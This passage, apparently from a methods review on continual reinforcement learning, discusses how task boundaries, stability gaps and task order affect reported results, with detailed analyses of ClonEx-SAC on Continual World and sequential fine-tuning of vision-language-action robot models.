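D₁ is the change in the distances between neighbouring tasks, and D₂ is the change for tasks further apart. The boundary-profile sensitivity, which is the average of D over many random shifts, was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. The order of these three values stayed the same when the researchers moved every boundary by two days and repeated the calculation.

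Part of this trend is expected, since one day is 11% of a 9-day task but only 2% of a 44-day task. A cut with low sensitivity can still give scores that differ from those of other cuts. The 44-day cut was the least sensitive to small shifts, but its forecasting errors were by far the furthest from the others.

A division into tasks can be stable and still hide changes in the reward layout. If an experimenter divides the grid's 500 episodes into tasks of 100, every task contains 50 episodes of each layout. The tasks all look the same, and moving every boundary by a few episodes barely changes that, so the division hides all nine swaps between layouts. To use the measure in reinforcement learning, an experimenter would also have to collect the data with a fixed set of policies, because an agent's experience changes as it learns.

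### Drops that tests at boundaries miss

Even when the division into tasks is sensible, tests at the end of each task can miss a temporary drop in performance. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) found that, in supervised learning, performance on earlier tasks falls sharply after a switch and then recovers partly or completely, and named this pattern the stability gap.

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in agents that balance a pole on a cart. They made three tasks by applying a different rotation or reflection to the four numbers that describe the state, leaving the dynamics and rewards unchanged. DQN and a version of SAC learned the problem with discrete actions, while DDPG (another actor-critic algorithm) and standard SAC learned it with continuous actions.

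The agents kept training on every task they had met, with equal amounts of data from each. The researchers tested them every 15 steps during the first 30,000 steps of each task and every 250 steps after that, using 50 random seeds. With each of the four algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely.

The training code normally emptied the replay buffers and reset the optimiser at each switch. The drops also occurred in control runs that did neither, so these steps alone do not explain them. For the two versions of SAC, the researchers also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between those saved at the end of successive tasks. On average, these networks performed about as well on the first task as the saved ones. The weights could therefore have moved from one saved network to the next without a large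 drop in performance, but training took them along a different path.

These agents received a task label in every observation, and the training code had access to the task boundaries. The study therefore shows that drops can occur even with full task information, but not how large they would be without it. Pusch and colleagues suggest a harder version of the benchmark that leaves out the label.

Several measures can capture such drops. *Don't Forget the Critic* (Poole, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on repeating cycles of five game tasks. Because every task comes both before and after every other, the paper does not separate forward from backward transfer. Its "Worst Transfer" score takes the lowest return on one task during training on another, subtracts the return just before that training, and divides by the highest return on the tested task. Suppose success on A falls from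 0.9 to 0.1 during training on A′ and then recovers to 0.6. The change by the end of training is −0.3/0.9 = −0.33, but Worst Transfer is −0.8/0.9 = −0.89.

*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* also proposes measuring the largest fall in performance within a moving window of tests. This works on a stream without task boundaries, but the experimenter has to choose the window's length.

Scores based on the lowest result need care because more tests produce lower minimums by chance. If an agent's true success rate stays at 0.9 and each test has 15 episodes, the lowest result among 2,000 independent tests will almost certainly be 0.6 or less. Averaging over seeds at each test time before taking the minimum greatly reduces this problem, but it can hide drops that occur at different times in different runs.

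### Variation between task orders

The choice of task order can also affect the score. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained four methods to forecast the movement of road users in four kinds of traffic layout. They ran each method three times on each of the 24 possible orders, for a total of 288 runs. Order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in their measures of current-task error and backward transfer (the effect of later training on earlier tasks).

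Nearly all of this effect came from which task was first, because the smallest task had too little data for a new network to learn it. The study does not involve reinforcement learning, and the first task's share of the effect might be very different if the tasks were equal in size. But an agent that starts with a hard exploration task could face a similar problem.

Li and colleagues divide the variation in a score Z into two parts:

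Var(Z) = average variance within an order + variance between the orders' averages.

Repeating one order with many seeds measures only the variation between seeds. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 between seeds and 0.05 between orders. Twenty seeds with one order give a standard error of 0.02/√20, or about 0.004, but this order's average may differ from the average over all orders by 0.05 or more. Ten random orders with two seeds each also take 20 runs, and they estimate the overall average with a standard error of about 0.016, which is larger because it covers both sources of variation.

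*Continual World* uses at least 20 seeds for most results and reports 90% intervals, but its main sequence has a fixed order, so the intervals do not reflect variation in task order. It also tests one alternative order, which did not change its conclusions. *MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical text, calculates its intervals by resampling eight task orders.

### What to report

A report on a task-agnostic agent should start with online return, given both as a total and as a curve over the run. The curve shows whether a low total comes from slow learning throughout or from losses after each change.

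The experimenter should also test copies of the agent on past conditions, testing often just after a change and less often later. The copies should receive no task label, and the original agent must not learn from the tests. An agent with memory may need an episode or two to recognise a condition, so it helps to report the first test episode separately from later ones. In a stream that drifts, the experimenter can save the conditions at a few points and use them for testing. In the drifting version of the grid, these could be the goal-reward pairs (+1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, +1).

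Frequent testing takes many episodes. The schedule that Pusch and colleagues used for the first 30,000 steps of a task requires 2,000 tests of 15 episodes, or 30,000 episodes for each condition. *Continual World* tests only every 20,000 steps. A pilot run can show how long the drops last, and the main runs can then use the widest spacing between tests that still captures them.

Researchers should report forgetting and forward transfer for several divisions into tasks, chosen before anyone has seen the results. For JellyBeanWorld, where the rewards change every 150,000 steps, these could be tasks of 75,000, 150,000 and 300,000 steps. The report should give the scores for each division separately instead of averaging them, because the differences between divisions are not random error. If the ranking of methods changes with the division, readers can see why from the success rates for each condition.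 Publishing those rates with their time steps also lets readers divide the runs in their own way, as long as the tests were frequent enough.

Confidence intervals should reflect variation across both seeds and task orders. Ten tasks have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the experimenter has to sample them and should use the same sample for every method. A bootstrap can then resample the orders and then the seeds within each order, using the difference between two methods on matching runs. If a deployment allows only one order, as when a robot always learns to grasp before learning to stack, the experimenter should keep that order and report intervals over seeds alone.

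## Judging a reported gain

Papers usually report a gain as one number, such as a success rate seven points above the previous best. Readers may draw any of four conclusions from that number, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method beats others that have the same information | runs in which every method has the same signals, stored data, training steps and tuning effort |
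| A particular mechanism causes the gain | runs without that mechanism, and runs in which a competitor has it too |
| The gain holds with hidden boundaries | new runs of the method and its competitors without the signal, on tasks of random length |
| The gain holds when change is gradual | new runs on streams that change at several speeds |

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an agent with a change detector may keep its lead over competitors when the task boundaries are hidden but abrupt, and lose it when the rewards drift. A drop in the method's own score doesn't refute either of the last two claims, because its competitors' scores may drop further.

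The speed of a gradual task change matters because a transition of 1,000 steps is practically a switch when each task lasts a million. The kind of change matters too. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) blurs the ten tasks of *Continual World* by spreading each task's data over three neighbouring stages, so a stage in the middle of the sequence mixes three tasks in equal parts. But no task has rewards that lie between those of two others. The learner also copies demonstrations, so it doesn't have to explore or discard outdated rewards. Success on this stream would therefore be weak evidence that a reinforcement-learning agent can cope with drifting rewards.

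### ClonEx-SAC on Continual World

*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced ClonEx-SAC, which reached a final success rate of 87% on the 20-task version of the benchmark, compared with 80% for PackNet, the previous best method. ClonEx-SAC's forward transfer was 0.54, compared with 0.18 for PackNet.

ClonEx-SAC extends SAC with behavioural cloning and a new way to explore. When a task ends, the agent draws 10,000 observations from its replay buffer and records the action probabilities that its trained actor gives for each. During later tasks, it minimises

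loss = SAC loss + 100 × average KL(current policy ‖ recorded policy).

The KL divergence is zero when the current network gives the recorded probabilities, and it grows as the network departs from them.

SAC starts each task with 10,000 random steps. ClonEx-SAC instead uses this phase to try each of its earlier policies on the new task, then follows the one with the highest return. Episodes last 200 steps, so the phase has 50 episodes, and trying all 19 earlier policies once on the 20th task would use 19 of them. As usual on this benchmark, each task has its own output layers and the critic is not protected against forgetting.

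| Component | Use of the boundary | Use of the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the actor's answers | starts when a task ends | a count of the boundaries is enough |
| Cloning penalty | none | matches each record to its output layer |
| Trying earlier policies | starts when a task begins | none, since the agent chooses by return |
| Separate output layers | adds or selects a layer | selects the layer in tests |
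| Emptying the buffer, restarting the optimiser | happens at every switch | none |

ClonEx-SAC and PackNet both use task boundaries and need the task identity in tests, but ClonEx-SAC also has the advantage of stored data. By the last of 20 tasks, it holds 190,000 observations from earlier tasks, while PackNet holds none. Wołczyk and colleagues list this storage among ClonEx-SAC's limitations because privacy rules, for example, may forbid it.

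Their ablations, which add or remove one component at a time, show where the gain comes from. Each result averages ten seeds.

| Method | Success, 10 tasks | Transfer, 10 tasks | Success, 20 tasks | Transfer, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| PackNet, best earlier policy explores | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Cloning, random actions | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
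| Cloning, random earlier policies explore | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| ClonEx-SAC | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

On the ten-task sequence, the 90% intervals for final success overlap (0.84 to 0.87 for ClonEx-SAC and 0.81 to 0.86 for PackNet). ClonEx-SAC has a clear lead in success only when the ten tasks repeat. Exploring with the best earlier policy adds 0.18 to the cloning agent's transfer on the repeating sequence but only 0.03 on the ten-task sequence, probably because one of the old output layers already solves the task in the second round.

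Using the earlier policies matters more than choosing the best of them. An agent that picks an earlier policy at random for each exploratory episode scores almost as well as one that chooses the best. On the 11th task, the random agent would pick the policy trained on the same task in about five of the 50 episodes, which seems to be nearly enough to match the other agent's scores.

On the ten tasks, cloning raises transfer from 0.31 for an unprotected network to 0.41, even when the agent explores at random. With only two tasks, it made almost no difference (0.37 with cloning and 0.35 without). Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that over a longer sequence the agent accumulates knowledge it can reuse, or that the penalty leads to more general features, but they did not test either explanation.

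These runs don't show what would happen with hidden boundaries, because every run used known ones. In one of the two-task experiments, however, carrying the old replay buffer into the new task reduced average transfer from 0.35 to −0.59. Emptying the buffer at the boundary therefore helps SAC greatly here, and a version of ClonEx-SAC without the boundary signal would need a good substitute. Resetting the optimiser seems unnecessary, since carrying over its running averages changed transfer by only 0.02, with an interval that includes zero. The search through earlier policies might also work without the signal, because an agent could start it whenever its return fell.

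ClonEx-SAC's lead might also be larger or smaller under other task orders. Wołczyk and colleagues used the benchmark's fixed order. *Continual World* also reports averages over 20 random orders of the ten tasks. PackNet's success fell from 0.83 in the fixed order to an average of 0.72 across the random orders, and its transfer fell from 0.21 to −0.04.

The design supports at most the claim that ClonEx-SAC learned the benchmark's tasks in their standard order faster than PackNet did, and finished with a higher success rate when the tasks repeated. This claim is limited to settings with known task boundaries, task identities provided during testing, and room for stored observations.

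### Later results on the benchmark

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Continual Reinforcement Learning through Fine-Grained Sparse Network Allocation*, raised success on the ten tasks to 95% with SSDE, a method that gives each task a sub-network and freezes the weights trained on earlier tasks. On the 20-task version, SSDE tied with ClonEx-SAC at 87%. SSDE had lower forward transfer than ClonEx-SAC on both versions, at 0.30 against 0.44 on ten tasks and 0.29 against 0.54 on 20.

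SSDE needs the task identity to select a sub-network. It also receives a written description of each task, which a pretrained language model converts into numbers, and tasks with similar descriptions share more of the network. A task number doesn't show which tasks are similar. The nine-point lead on ten tasks therefore comes from comparing a method that has descriptions with one that has stored data. Zheng and colleagues also note that in the 20-task version, ClonEx-SAC starts the second round with data and policies for every task it will face, while SSDE treats each repeat as new.

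Scores from different papers are hard to combine. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a PackNet score of 0.292 on the ten-task sequence over three seeds, compared with 0.84 in the ClonEx-SAC paper. That difference of 0.55 is far larger than any of the gains in dispute. In the same table of the 2026 paper, CompoNet, which freezes old policies and adds modules, scored 0.208. But *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which introduced CompoNet, reports that the method performed best on the 20-task sequence.

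Papers also use different versions of the tasks under the same name. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the 20-task sequence but uses version 2 of the tasks, which has 39 numbers per observation instead of 12. *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) keeps version 1 for its Continual World experiment and uses version 3 elsewhere. A reader should compare methods only within one paper, unless two papers reproduce each other's baseline scores.

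### Sequential fine-tuning of vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained such models on one task after another with no protection against forgetting. Researchers usually include this procedure, called sequential fine-tuning, as a lower bound. Here it performed about as well as the best continual-learning methods, and the models forgot very little.

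The main model, OpenVLA-OFT, has seven billion parameters. Training leaves these weights frozen and learns a small correction to them by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. The reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts in groups of eight. An attempt with return R has the advantage

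Â = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the actions from the successful attempts more likely.

Hu and colleagues used three suites from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, with five training tasks each. They also ran two other models on four tasks each from the RoboCasa and ManiSkill simulators. The table gives success in percent, averaged over three seeds, and forgetting in percentage points.

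| Suite and model | Before training | Sequential fine-tuning | Best competitor | Joint training | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO spatial, OpenVLA-OFT | 56.9 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 85.8 | 0.3 |
| LIBERO object, OpenVLA-OFT | 55.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 95.7 | 1.0 |
| LIBERO long-horizon, OpenVLA-OFT | 83.0 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | −2.4 |
| RoboCasa, Pi-0 | 18.9 | 29.5 | not reported | 31.4 | −0.1 |
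| ManiSkill, OpenVLA | 51.6 | 70.9 | not reported | 72.8 | −1.0 |

Hu and colleagues compared sequential fine-tuning with EWC, two replay methods, a method that gives each task its own LoRA weights, a method with different learning rates for different layers, and RETAIN, which merges only part of each task's weight change into the model. Sequential fine-tuning led the best of these by about one point on each LIBERO suite. The standard error of each lead is also about one point, so the results better support the claim that sequential fine-tuning matches the best competitor than the claim that it beats it. Its lead over EWC is clearer, at 15.1 points on the spatial suite. Hu and colleagues tuned the competitors' own settings but did no tuning for sequential fine-tuning, which makes its performance more impressive.

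In both training and tests, the model always receives an instruction that identifies its task. Hu and colleagues argue that this is natural and necessary for a policy that acts on instructions. In the object suite, the five instructions differ only in the product that the robot should put in the basket, such as milk or butter. Each task always has the same instruction, so the instruction could serve as a label. The model also seems to use the instruction's meaning, because success on five spatial tasks that it never trained on rose from 51.5% to 57.1%.

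The learning rule does not use the task boundary. Sequential fine-tuning does not compute parameter importances or add layers when the task changes. GRPO trains on fresh attempts at the current task, so there is no buffer of old rewards to empty. The experimenter's schedule starts the next task after a fixed number of episodes (10,240 in the spatial and object suites). An auditor should still check whether the published code resets the optimiser or the LoRA weights at that point.

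Several competing methods use more information than sequential fine-tuning does. EWC and RETAIN act when a task ends, and the method with separate LoRA weights activates the set that matches the current task. One replay method also stores expert demonstrations. Sequential fine-tuning performed about as well as all of them without this information, so extra boundary information cannot explain its success.

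Hu and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing one component of the method at a time on the spatial suite. Final success was 81.2% with the full method. It fell to 29.9% when the model copied demonstrations instead of learning from reward, to 13.1% with a small network of 12 million parameters, and to 7.3% without LoRA. The small network also had a different architecture and far less pretraining, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

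LoRA does more than limit how complex the weight changes can be. At a much higher rank of 512, its changes were about as complex on average as those of full fine-tuning, but forgetting was 0.6 points instead of 40.9. Full fine-tuning spread its changes much less evenly across layers, which Hu and colleagues think may overwrite earlier knowledge in the layers that change most.

None of these experiments removed the instruction, so they don't show how much of the low forgetting depends on it. Removing it would be too harsh a test, since the robot couldn't tell at first whether to fetch milk or butter. A more useful control would replace each instruction with an arbitrary code, such as "task 3". If forgetting stayed low, a bare label would be enough. If it rose, the meaning of the instructions would matter too, although the unfamiliar wording could also account for some of the increase.

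If the model still receives the instruction, hiding the task boundary should change little, because no part of the learning rule depends on it. There is also reason to expect success when tasks mix gradually, since the model did well at both extremes of mixing, abrupt sequences and joint training. A run with mixed tasks would be easy to add. These expectations do not extend to changes that the instruction does not mention, such as a gripper that slowly wears out, which the experiments do not cover.

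The result is also limited to refining skills that a model partly has. Each model had already been trained on demonstrations from the same simulator, and Hu and colleagues chose training tasks on which it succeeded sometimes but not always. An agent that starts from scratch, as in *Continual World*, faces a harder problem.

### Misreading a result without boundaries

Readers can also overrate a task-agnostic result. If each observation shows which task is in force, an agent's success without a task label is little evidence that it can handle tasks that look alike. Such cues arise easily. In one of Hu and colleagues' robustness tests, every task had its own camera position, so the image could have identified the task even without the instruction.

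A fixed switching interval can have a similar effect, because tuning can fit a method's settings to that interval. If a method's lead shrinks when task lengths are random, part of the lead probably came from the regular schedule.

The opposite mistake is to blame a learning rule for its detector's failure. Suppose someone adds a change detector to ClonEx-SAC, and it detects a new task 50,000 steps late. The replay buffer holds a million samples, so about 500 of the 10,000 observations that the agent records would come from the new task. Until the detection, at least 95% of the agent's training data would come from the old task, so it would learn little about the new one. A low score would therefore be weak evidence about how well cloning works.

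Three extra runs can show whether a low score comes from the boundary detector or the learning rule. The agent receives the true boundaries on time in the first run, 50,000 steps late in the second, and on time but mixed with the detector's false alarms in the third. If the score recovers in the first run, the learning rule works and the detector needs improvement. The other two runs then show whether delays or false alarms lower the score more. If the score stays low in the first run, a better detector will not help.

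### When engineers schedule the training

One objection is that many real systems have known boundaries. A company that trains a robot model in stages chooses the tasks, sets the budget for each and decides when to move on. Hu and colleagues' experiments closely resemble this setup.

Assuming known task boundaries is reasonable for staged training, and the assumption needs no further defence if a paper specifies this use. But results obtained under it then support claims only about deployments that train in stages.

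An engineer's training schedule also does not automatically supply all the task information a method needs. ClonEx-SAC needs the task identity at test time, so its 87% applies to a robot that receives a task number with every job. PackNet needs the number of stages in advance, which a company that keeps adding products may not know.

### A form for reporting the assumption

A short form in the paper would let readers check these points without searching the code. This one describes Hu and colleagues' study.

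| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | training a pretrained robot model in scheduled stages |
| Stream | four or five tasks per suite, with abrupt switches after a fixed number of episodes; one longer run with 30 tasks |
| Information in training | a written instruction that identifies the task |
| Information in tests | the same instruction |
| Parts of the method that act at a boundary | none in the learning rule; the schedule changes the task |
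| Extra information for competitors | boundaries for EWC and RETAIN; identity for separate LoRA weights; demonstrations for one replay method |
| Tuning | standard settings for sequential fine-tuning; a small search for the competitors' own settings |
| Runs without task information | none |
| Runs with gradual change | none |
| Seeds and task orders | three seeds; four orders on the spatial suite, one on the others |
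| Claim | with instructions that identify the task, sequential fine-tuning matches more complex methods and forgets little when it refines existing skills |
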